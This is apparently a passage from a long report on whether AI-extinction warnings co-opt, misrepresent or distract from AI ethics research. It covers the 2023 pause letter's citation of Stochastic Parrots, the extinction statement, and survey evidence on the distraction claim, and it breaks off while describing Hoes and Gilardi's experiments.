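# AI ethics researchers' charge that extinction warnings co-opt their work

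## The two research communities and what co-optation means

Two research communities study how artificial intelligence can go wrong. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the social effects of AI systems in use, such as bias, surveillance, labor conditions and concentrated power. AI safety deals largely with the loss of human control over advanced AI and, at the extreme, with extinction risk, the possibility that such a system kills all or nearly all people. Since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, prominent AI ethics researchers have argued that extinction warnings draw attention away from people AI already harms, serve the interests of the companies that build it, reflect a suspect ideology, and use the credibility of research on bias and labor without sharing its aims. Only the last complaint is co-optation in the strict sense, though writers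 often use the word for all four.

### Concerns, venues and institutions

In a talk in late 2022, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, said that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, retells the story and considers the remark exaggerated, though truer than one might wish. Häggström, a mathematician whose own work is mostly on the safety side, attributes the difference between the fields to emphasis. AI ethics researchers tend to start from systems already on the market, while AI safety researchers tend to start from a system that could rival humanity for control and ask what happens if its goals differ from ours.

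Many of them expect that danger to arrive with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though the definition is disputed. Much of the field's money and many of its recruits come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund what does the most good. Some effective altruists also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the overriding one. Not everyone who works on AI safety holds this view. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, write that oversimplified stories spread when the two sides avoid each other, such as that all safety researchers are strong longtermists or that AI ethics is only about algorithmic fairness. Häggström adds that "near-term" and "long-term" have become poor labels for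 the two fields, because many safety researchers expect the decisive systems within years.

AI ethics is organized more like a conventional academic field than AI safety is. Its two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing systems) and AIES (on the ethics of AI and its place in society), first met in February 2018. The AI Now Institute had opened at New York University the year before. These dates come from the opening article of *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal issue edited by the technology policy scholar Ben Green. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, and much of its newest work appears as preprints or as posts on forums such as LessWrong. Its institutions include nonprofits like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety, a British government body (the AI Security Institute),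 and teams inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A large part of the field therefore works for the companies that AI ethics researchers criticize, though AI ethics researchers have also worked inside companies, including Microsoft, Google and Facebook.

The boundary between AI ethics and AI safety is loose. Green's article on the rise of "tech ethics" lists the founding of OpenAI in 2015, with its talk of an "existential threat", among the technology industry's ethics initiatives. Researchers in both fields now work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, undocumented training data, misuse and weak governance, though they often use the same tool for different purposes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that AI ethics researchers study explanations of a model's decisions so that people can hold somebody accountable when the model fails, while safety researchers study them to prevent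 the failure.

### Stochastic Parrots and the departures from Google

Several people who later objected to the extinction warnings had already been in a dispute with an AI company over what its researchers could publish. The dispute concerned *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a FAccT paper on whether language models could be too big. A language model learns to predict pieces of text from the text around them. Between 2019 and 2021, the largest models grew from 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, to 1.57 trillion.

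Bender and colleagues first objected to the environmental harm of training large models. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. They asked whether it was fair that people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models while nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They also objected to the training data. Text from the internet overrepresents the views of those who already dominate it, including racist and misogynistic views, and developers were collecting more text than they could document. Finally, they warned that readers find meaning in fluent text even though the model, in their view, only manipulates linguistic form. The first two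 objections don't depend on this last claim, which has become harder to defend because language models now do work that few people in 2021 expected of text prediction.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. Late in 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for complying and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru has always said the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. In February 2021, Google also dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Press reports at the time said she had been searching her own correspondence for evidence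 of how Google had treated Gebru.

The dispute is visible in the published paper's author list, where one of the four authors appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", affiliated with "The Aether". In slides from a talk later that year, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) listed Margaret Mitchell as a collaborator, along with three other Google researchers who are not on the paper's author list.

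In December 2021, a year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from charitable foundations. She wanted researchers to be able to study AI's effects on marginalized communities without depending on a technology company. Gebru and Mitchell's experience helps to explain the tone of the later charge. They had lost their jobs in a conflict that began with a paper on the risks of language models, and two years later they watched people listen respectfully as AI company executives warned about the same technology.

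### Two present harms

Present harms are damage that AI systems and the companies behind them already do. One well-known example is bias in COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants.

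The maker, Northpointe, answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides' calculations were correct. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot be equally predictive for both groups and also make each kind of mistake equally often for both. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness to give up, and the defendants in Broward County had no part in that choice.

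The labor case concerns ChatGPT. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had contracted with Sama, an outsourcing firm whose workers in Kenya read and labeled passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter that would keep such text from users. The workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, and some told the magazine the material had left them with lasting mental distress. Sama disputed parts of this account, including the workload, and said counseling was available. The filter was a safety feature in the ordinary sense of the word, which is one reason AI ethics researchers object when another community calls its own subject "safety".

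### Co-optation and its neighbors

The classic account of co-optation is the American sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. This federal agency built dams, sold electricity and ran farm programs across a poor region of the South. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to protect the organization from a threat.

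He found it in two forms. Formal co-optation gave local people seats on committees and associations, so that they shared public responsibility for the agency's work without much power over it. Informal co-optation was a quieter arrangement with people who already had power. The agency let the agricultural colleges and their allies among the better-off farmers steer its farm programs in return for political protection. Absorbing them also changed the agency, which gave ground on public ownership of land around its reservoirs and sided against a federal program for poor farmers.

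Scholars of social movements took the concept of co-optation, which had referred to people, and applied it to ideas. Striedinger (2016), in *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective*, uses Burke and Bernstein's definition, in which opponents "adopt aspects of the content of a movement's discourse, while subverting its intent". AI ethics researchers were using the concept in both senses before anyone applied it to extinction warnings. Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, worried that public participation in AI projects could become a mechanism of co-optation, and recalled that colonial governments had claimed legitimacy through traditional participatory structures. Green (2021) described companies that adopt their critics' ideas without acting on the critics' demands or giving them authority over decisions. He also described "ethics-washing",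 the use of ethical language to defuse criticism and resist regulation. AI ethics researchers already had this suspicion about corporate ethics boards when they directed it at AI safety in 2023.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh apply the concept directly to the two communities. They describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which both groups attend the same conferences and standards meetings and list their own priorities, but never discuss how these fit together. This makes "superficial co-optation" easy, because people can mention the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods, priorities or commitments. The description can apply to either community. An AI ethics researcher who added a paragraph on catastrophe to a grant application and changed nothing else would also fit it.

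In this report, co-optation means taking up a critic's language, work or people in a way that strengthens one's own position and leaves one's priorities unchanged. Three other complaints are often called co-optation too, and a hypothetical case helps distinguish them. Suppose an institute worried about extinction publishes a plan for licensing the largest AI models, and the plan opens with two pages on biased court software.

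If lawmakers read the plan and shelve a bill on algorithmic discrimination, the plan has distracted them. It could have done so without the two pages, because distraction doesn't require borrowing anyone's work. If the institute uses the research on court software without credit, or presents the researchers as supporters without asking them, that is appropriation, which means using a group's work or cause for one's own ends without its consent, due credit or a share in decisions. If the largest AI companies then get the licensing terms written so that smaller rivals cannot meet them, the result is regulatory capture, which the institute may not have wanted either. Co-optation happens if the two pages win the institute a hearing among civil rights groups while its budget, research and legislative demands stay the same, even if it credits the researchers fully.

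Published work does not always distinguish distraction from co-optation. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) reports the view that technology magnates use existential risk as a smokescreen against regulation, and calls this "a classic scenario of co-optation". But it mostly describes distraction, in which legislators lose sight of existing risks. It comes closest to co-optation when it describes the magnates looking like conscientious friends of regulation. The passage leaves open whether they took anything from AI ethics researchers to achieve that look. The distinction matters because proving distraction requires evidence that attention or money went elsewhere, while proving co-optation requires evidence of what the other side took and what it gained.

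### Four questions for a bridging gesture

People worried about extinction sometimes address present harms in a statement, a citation, a policy proposal or a joint project. Such a gesture may be the start of an alliance or a case of co-optation, and the wording alone will rarely show which. None of the writers above supplies a checklist, so the four questions below are a working test assembled for this report from their accounts. The test is not an established one in the literature.

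1. Was credit given? A general remark that "bias matters too" differs from naming the people who documented the bias and saying what they found.
2. Did the other side consent? Nobody needs permission to cite a published paper, and no one person can consent on behalf of AI ethics. Consent matters when a speaker enlists particular people, by using their names or by claiming to speak for their cause.
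3. Did money or priorities move? This is the point on which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's description turns. Evidence would be a new budget line, a changed research agenda, or a clause on discrimination that its sponsors defend when the bargaining gets hard.
4. Did the other side gain a say? Selznick's committees are the warning here, since a seat can be worth very little. The thing to look for is a decision that came out differently because AI ethics researchers, or the people whom a system harms, were in the room.

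The questions differ in how hard they are to satisfy. Giving credit takes almost no effort, so omitting it reveals more than giving it does. Giving people a say is harder, and AI safety researchers have had little practice at it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that participatory methods, common in AI ethics, are almost absent from AI safety. A gesture that fails on the first two questions looks like appropriation. One that passes on credit but fails on the last two may be co-optation, but the definition also requires that the speaker came out stronger, which none of the four questions covers. A single sentence about bias in an otherwise unrelated speech may fail all four and still be too slight to have benefited anyone.

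### Motive and effect

All four questions concern what people did and what followed. They leave out the speaker's motives, although much of the anger in the dispute is about them. Burke and Bernstein use the word "opponents" in their definition, and *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* says that those who co-opt mostly act manipulatively. Selznick's account, however, doesn't require bad intent. An official of the Tennessee Valley Authority could believe wholeheartedly in grassroots democracy and still help hand the farm programs to the farmers who needed them least.

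The same can happen with a warning about AI. A researcher who sincerely fears extinction, and who also cares about biased courts, signs a public statement. A company's lobbyist then quotes it to persuade lawmakers that the real danger lies in future systems and that only the leading developers understand it well enough to help write the rules. The researcher has helped the company, even though she was sincere. Conversely, a company that pays for an audit of court software purely for publicity may still spare some defendants a wrong score.

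Motive and effect also call for different evidence. Showing a motive requires private correspondence, or a record of what people did when their stated principles conflicted with their interests, while showing an effect requires budgets, bills and press coverage, and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Häggström separates the two when writing about distraction. He considers it an empirical question, which could come out either way, whether attention to AI safety reduces attention to AI ethics, but he regards the suggestion that people raise safety concerns expressly in order to distract as a conspiracy theory. Attention to safety could still reduce attention to ethics even if nobody intends it to.

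Striedinger urges similar caution in a study of gender equality work at Austrian universities. She found programs that looked like textbook co-optation. Feminists had demanded that men and women share care work equally, and universities had turned the demand into schemes for keeping family duties from interfering with women's careers. Yet Austrian law had also imposed a 50 percent quota for women on the universities' decision-making bodies, and some equality officers were using management procedures to run projects that kept their feminist character. Striedinger argues that calling all of this co-optation oversimplifies what happened and sets potential allies against each other. The officers she interviewed knew that their work could serve ends they did not share, and they looked for ways to use the same procedures for their own.

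## The 2023 open letters and how AI ethics researchers answered them

The charge became a public dispute in the last week of March 2023, when several researchers objected to the citation of their work in a footnote to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). This open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technologies, called on AI companies to pause training their most powerful models. It cited the Stochastic Parrots paper as evidence for its first sentence. Two months later, another nonprofit published a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics accused both organizations of borrowing credibility, the first from other people's research and the second from better-established dangers.

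### How citations and signatures lend authority

Few readers look up a footnote. Most assume that somebody has checked the claim, so a citation can make a sentence more believable even if the cited work doesn't support it. In medicine, *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reviews the evidence for removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, and describes a "frenzy of mutual citation" among researchers who already believed in the operation. Across 51 follow-up studies, an article questioning whether the operation worked received two citations. The review's method comes from a researcher named Greenberg, who found that citation alone can turn a hypothesis into an accepted fact. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies a similar method to claims about food and water, following references through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents and looking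 for trails that ended in a document without the claim.

Those researchers studied decades of papers, while the pause letter had one short reference list. But the letter reached far more people than a surgical journal does, and hardly any of them would have opened the works it cited.

Signatures, like citations, lend authority. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, credit experts' signatures with giving the pause letter the credibility that made it famous. Unlike researchers, who have no control over who cites them, signatories agreed to appear.

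### The pause letter

The institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies would not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance.

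The institute also listed longer-term measures, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and systems for watermarking AI output and recording where a text or image came from. It did not ask anyone to withdraw a product already on the market.

Academics make up most of the institute's list of prominent signatories, though news stories led with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Häggström signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Some people who work on ethics also signed, including Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. Communications of the ACM noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company did not sign.

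The institute counted 27,565 signatures on May 5. Struckman and Kupiec give a figure of more than 50,000 for about the same time, and the difference may be names that the institute had not yet verified. Early versions of the list included people posing as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

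The letter opens with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The institute added that extensive research had shown this, and a footnote on the word "research" lists twelve works. Critics and journalists often mentioned that the Stochastic Parrots paper comes first, though the list is alphabetical and Bender's name begins with B. At least seven of the other works deal with advanced systems that people might fail to control. They include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Max Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president.

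Some of the letter's warnings were about social harms rather than loss of control. The institute asked whether we should let machines fill the media with propaganda or "automate away all the jobs". But the text of the letter contains nothing about bias, discrimination, data workers or the environment, which were most of what Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had written about.

### The reply of March 31

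Bender objected on Twitter as soon as the letter appeared. In posts that Vice quoted, she said the harms in her paper were about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems, and had "never been about 'too powerful AI'". Gebru found it ironic that the institute wanted to pause whatever came after GPT-4 but did not address the concerns about GPT-4 itself. The philosopher Émile Torres told Popular Science, in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that the institute had not acknowledged the harm OpenAI had already done, and cited the pay of the Kenyan contractors who reviewed graphic content for ChatGPT.

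On March 31 Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell published a joint reply through DAIR, Gebru's institute. In the passages quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they began by agreeing with a number of the recommendations, such as provenance and watermarking, and said they had proposed them in the 2021 paper.

They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and deceives people into believing that a sentient being is behind the text. They rejected the choice between a flourishing future and a catastrophic one as a fantasy that distracts from what companies are doing now. They attributed the institute's outlook to longtermism.

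PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the harms the four researchers named instead: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to build products that profit a handful of owners; the spread of synthetic media reproduces oppression and endangers the information people rely on; and power gathers in few hands, which worsens social inequality. The four wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. Such rules would cover GPT-4 and every smaller model in use, while the proposed pause would have applied only to models nobody had yet trained.

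The two sides also disagreed about why companies were racing. The institute described an "out-of-control race", and Struckman and Kupiec found that many signatories blamed competition more than they blamed the companies. If that is right, no company can safely slow down alone, and a pause that binds all of them makes sense. The four authors answered that the race was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". They denied that society's task was to "adapt" to whatever a few privileged people chose to build. On this view, regulation should target how companies behave, and a pause at the frontier would not change most of that behavior.

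The reply's dismissal of human-competitive systems as imaginary has become hard to defend, as has the paper's claim about linguistic form. But more capable systems may make some of the reply's complaints about data, labor and power more pressing.

Mitchell, by then chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, commented separately in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Her larger complaint was that, by taking many questionable ideas for granted, the institute had put forward priorities and a story about AI that benefited its own supporters. She said ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

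Reuters also reported a different objection from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the letter cited. She had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could worsen existential threats, for instance by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. She agreed with parts of the letter but disagreed with how it used her work, because AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Her objection is useful evidence because it cannot be attributed to a general dismissal of existential risk. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work was also cited, stood by the letter.

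### The institute's answer

The Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) on the same day as the joint reply. Asked whether the letter meant it did not care about present harms, the institute answered "Absolutely not". It named discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labor, weapons and environmental damage, and thanked the "many scholars" who had brought these to light. It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. It said present and future risks were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

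The institute responded to the criticism about hype by saying that it assumed AGI was possible and might come sooner than many expected, but that it could be wrong. For the definition that Mitchell found missing, it suggested a threshold based on the total computation used to train a model.

The list of harms in these answers is close to the one the institute's critics had drawn up, and including it would have changed how the letter read. But the answers include no scholars' names and no response to the complaint about the citation. Tegmark responded to that complaint himself, telling Reuters that when the institute cites people, "it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they endorse the letter.

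### Whether the citation misrepresented the paper

The institute needed no permission to cite a published paper, and it gave full credit. If it appropriated anything, it did so by misrepresenting what the paper shows.

The paper supports part of the letter's opening sentence, since Bender and colleagues argued that large language models present "real-world risks of harm" to society. But the institute wrote about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", while Bender and colleagues held that "no actual language understanding is taking place" even when a model does well on a test of it. They wanted people to keep the models' limits in view, partly to reduce hype that misleads the public and researchers. They considered the institute's sentence to be hype, although it cited their paper as support.

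The citation can be defended if "human-competitive" describes performance alone, which is how the institute used it when it told critics that AI was already human-competitive at many tasks. A model that produces convincing paragraphs competes with human writers whether or not it understands what it writes, and Bender and colleagues had warned about the effects of such text. On this reading, the paper supports the sentence for one class of systems. The defense weakens a few lines later, where the institute wrote of "digital minds", and a reader who had not seen the paper would not know that Bender and colleagues rejected the idea.

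Tegmark's account of citation weakens the institute's position. By ordinary scholarly custom, a cited work has to support the claim, whatever its authors think of the sentence. Tegmark said the institute was claiming that the authors endorsed the sentence, but they had publicly said they did not.

The paper supports only part of the conclusion the institute used it for. Bender and colleagues had asked how big a language model should be and encouraged research that did not depend on ever larger ones. The institute wanted to step back from a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". Both wanted the growth to slow. But the paper's reasons, such as undocumented training data and environmental harm, apply just as much to models that already existed in 2021, so they don't support drawing the line immediately above GPT-4. The institute also attached no citation to watermarking,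 which the four authors said they had proposed in 2021. Others had proposed it too, so the omission doesn't deprive them of credit, but a footnote there would have reported their views correctly.

A loose citation among twelve is a common academic fault, and most authors who find one grumble and move on. It is harder to excuse the institute for keeping the citation once it knew the authors thought their work had been misused. The institute's version of May 5, five weeks after the joint reply, has the same sentence with the same paper first in the footnote.

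The institute probably gained little from the citation, though. Musk's name drew the coverage, and the footnote became news because the people cited in it objected. Strictly speaking, co-optation requires the borrower to end up stronger, and this citation led to a week of headlines about experts disowning the letter. The evidence supports the narrower complaint that the institute misdescribed a piece of research and did not correct the description when the researchers objected.

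### What the signatories believed

The institute also gained authority from the people who signed, many of whom had reservations. Struckman and Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, and they spoke with 21 people.

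Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the main signatories would attract public attention. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. James Koppel, a software researcher who did take those outcomes seriously, argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4.

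Most interviewees talked about job losses. They also worried about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in developing countries, who look at traumatic material all day without psychological support and earn a tiny fraction of what the platforms' employees earn. DAIR could have made the same complaint. Very few interviewees mentioned the environment, which Bender and colleagues had put first.

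In a shorter account for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec repeat that many of the people they heard from were not mainly concerned about existential risk. The finding is weak evidence about signatories as a whole. The study was a course paper, only about a quarter of the emails got a response, and MIT was overrepresented among the invitations. Struckman and Kupiec give no number for the "large majority", and none of the statements they asked people to rate was about extinction. They also did most of their interviews in late April and early May, after critics had spent weeks attacking the letter for ignoring present harms, which may have led some signatories to stress those harms.

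Even so, the interviews suggest that the signatories did not all share one ideology. Winfield and Vardi cared about some of the same problems as the institute's critics, but signed a letter that barely mentions those problems. They did so knowingly, so nobody appropriated anything from them. But people who saw a long list of eminent names under a warning about nonhuman minds that might "replace us" would have overestimated how many signatories feared that.

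### The extinction statement of May 2023

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organization in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. It made no specific demands. Goudarzi (2023), writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories.

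This time the company leaders signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), Altman had faulted the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement avoided that problem by not asking for a pause. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a later look at the period, groups the two texts as "the Pause letters", although only the March letter asked for one. It also records the complaint that some signatories ran the companies and could have paused development themselves.

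The Center cited nobody, so critics could not accuse it of misusing their research. Sasha Luccioni, a climate and AI researcher at Hugging Face, instead told Ars Technica that naming extinction beside pandemics lends the extinction risk credibility. In March she had told Vice that the pause letter was "essentially misdirection", and had asked for more openness about training data and for laws on where and when companies may use language models.

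The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives her objection some support. The statement compares priorities, and people can prioritize an unlikely danger because it would be terrible. The Center's headline went further and compared the risks themselves, describing a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Readers already know why pandemics and nuclear war belong on the list, since pandemics have killed millions of people and nuclear arsenals exist, but neither the statement nor the headline gives a reason for adding AI.

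Still, people often explain an unfamiliar danger by comparing it with a familiar one, and nobody could prove a risk of human extinction by pointing to earlier cases. Hendrycks also used the comparison to call for preparation, saying that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that governments should set up safeguards against AI before they needed them. Luccioni is right that the wording makes the danger seem credible without arguing for it, but her objection doesn't address how likely the danger is, which determines whether that credibility is deserved.

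The Center did mention present harms. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" in a preamble to the statement and said people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. In its press release, the Center called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. Hendrycks gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of immediate risks, but neither bias nor labor appears in the release.

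Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna of DAIR answered in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity." Gebru signed a separate statement against AI harms, along with former White House advisers and researchers from Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, shared the statement. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that she added the position of her AI policy working group, whose members held that both present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserved urgent attention.

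## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Nelson's group assumed that people could take both kinds of danger seriously at once. Many critics of the 2023 letters doubted this and made what is often called the distraction claim, that attention to extinction risk reduces the attention, money or regulation given to present harms. For years people on both sides asserted their views without looking for evidence.

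### The claim from 2016 to 2026

The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms predates ChatGPT. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology and co-founded the AI Now Institute in 2017, made it in June 2016 in the New York Times piece *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", and called this hand-wringing a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into machine learning. She suggested that the imbalance arose because the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator".

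That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) developed the argument in *Nature*. After helping to organize four workshops for a White House report on AI, they thought the field had a blind spot. Hospitals and courts were already using AI systems, but researchers had no agreed way to assess the lasting effects on people. Meanwhile, hypothetical cases such as a machine that destroys humanity had dominated public debate.

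Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study the institutions around a system as well as the system itself. One of their examples was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations but recommended sending home patients with asthma, even though they were at high risk. The model had learned from hospital records in which these patients rarely appeared as needing further care, because the hospital always put them straight into intensive care. Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies to put much more money into research of this kind. They called thought experiments valuable but insufficient, and did not ask anyone to stop discussing extinction.

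In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors told readers in an editorial headline to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024) quotes the editorial at length in *Big bang, low bar*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two complaints in it: that talk of doomsday drives nations to race each other, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of regulation. The editors were worried about lawmakers, whereas Crawford and Calo had worried mainly about what researchers studied and funders paid for.

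In their Scientific American essay, Hanna and Bender accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They said one result was the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they called toothless. The magazine printed the essay the following February as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

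In bioethics, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make a milder version of the charge in *AI and the falling sky*. They argue that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight and lose sight of immediate threats. One of their examples is a preliminary study in which GPT-4's diagnoses and treatment advice varied with a patient's race or gender. They say people also neglect AI's medical benefits and other dangers, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant microbes. They want a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction risk seriously alongside these other concerns.

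Jecker and colleagues offer little evidence that extinction warnings pushed anything aside. They write that other threats to humanity are conspicuously absent from most discussions of AI and extinction, yet they quote the May 2023 statement, which names pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists about AI tools in research, in which 58 percent said the tools could entrench bias or discrimination in data. *Nature* did not ask the scientists to compare bias with extinction, but their answers hardly suggest that they had forgotten about bias.

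Bender was still making the claim in May 2026. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that AI companies were saying "look over here" while environmental destruction and labor exploitation continued. She was attributing a commercial motive to the companies, which is a separate charge.

### Four things a warning could displace

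Extinction warnings might displace public concern, press coverage, money or lawmakers' time, and could displace some of these without displacing others. A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about biased courts, because people don't have a fixed amount of worry. But a newspaper has limited space on its front page, a foundation has limited money to give away each year, and a legislative committee has limited time for hearings.

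Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave the fullest account of how extinction warnings might draw attention away from present harms in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They are three university researchers and a Google vice president, and they wrote in response to the May 2023 statement. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers can't consider every danger at once. They added that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole public discussion can settle on one dramatic subject.

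They added that even if lawmakers had unlimited time, rules designed with superintelligence in mind may suit present problems badly. Restricting the open release of AI models, for instance, makes sense to someone who fears a system escaping human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

This mechanism is plausible, but Richards and colleagues did not measure it. Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance who is closer to the AI safety side, complained in 2023 that almost nobody on either side had measured it. Grunewald looked at five kinds of evidence: policies adopted since the warnings, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a parallel with environmentalism. Grunewald called each kind weak, but thought that together they gave some reason to believe the warnings had not so far reduced attention or resources for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues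 rely heavily on this work.

### Public concern

The best evidence on any of the four is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses before each study, 69 in all, which keeps researchers from choosing hypotheses to fit the results.

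Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about its immediate dangers, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

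Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures.

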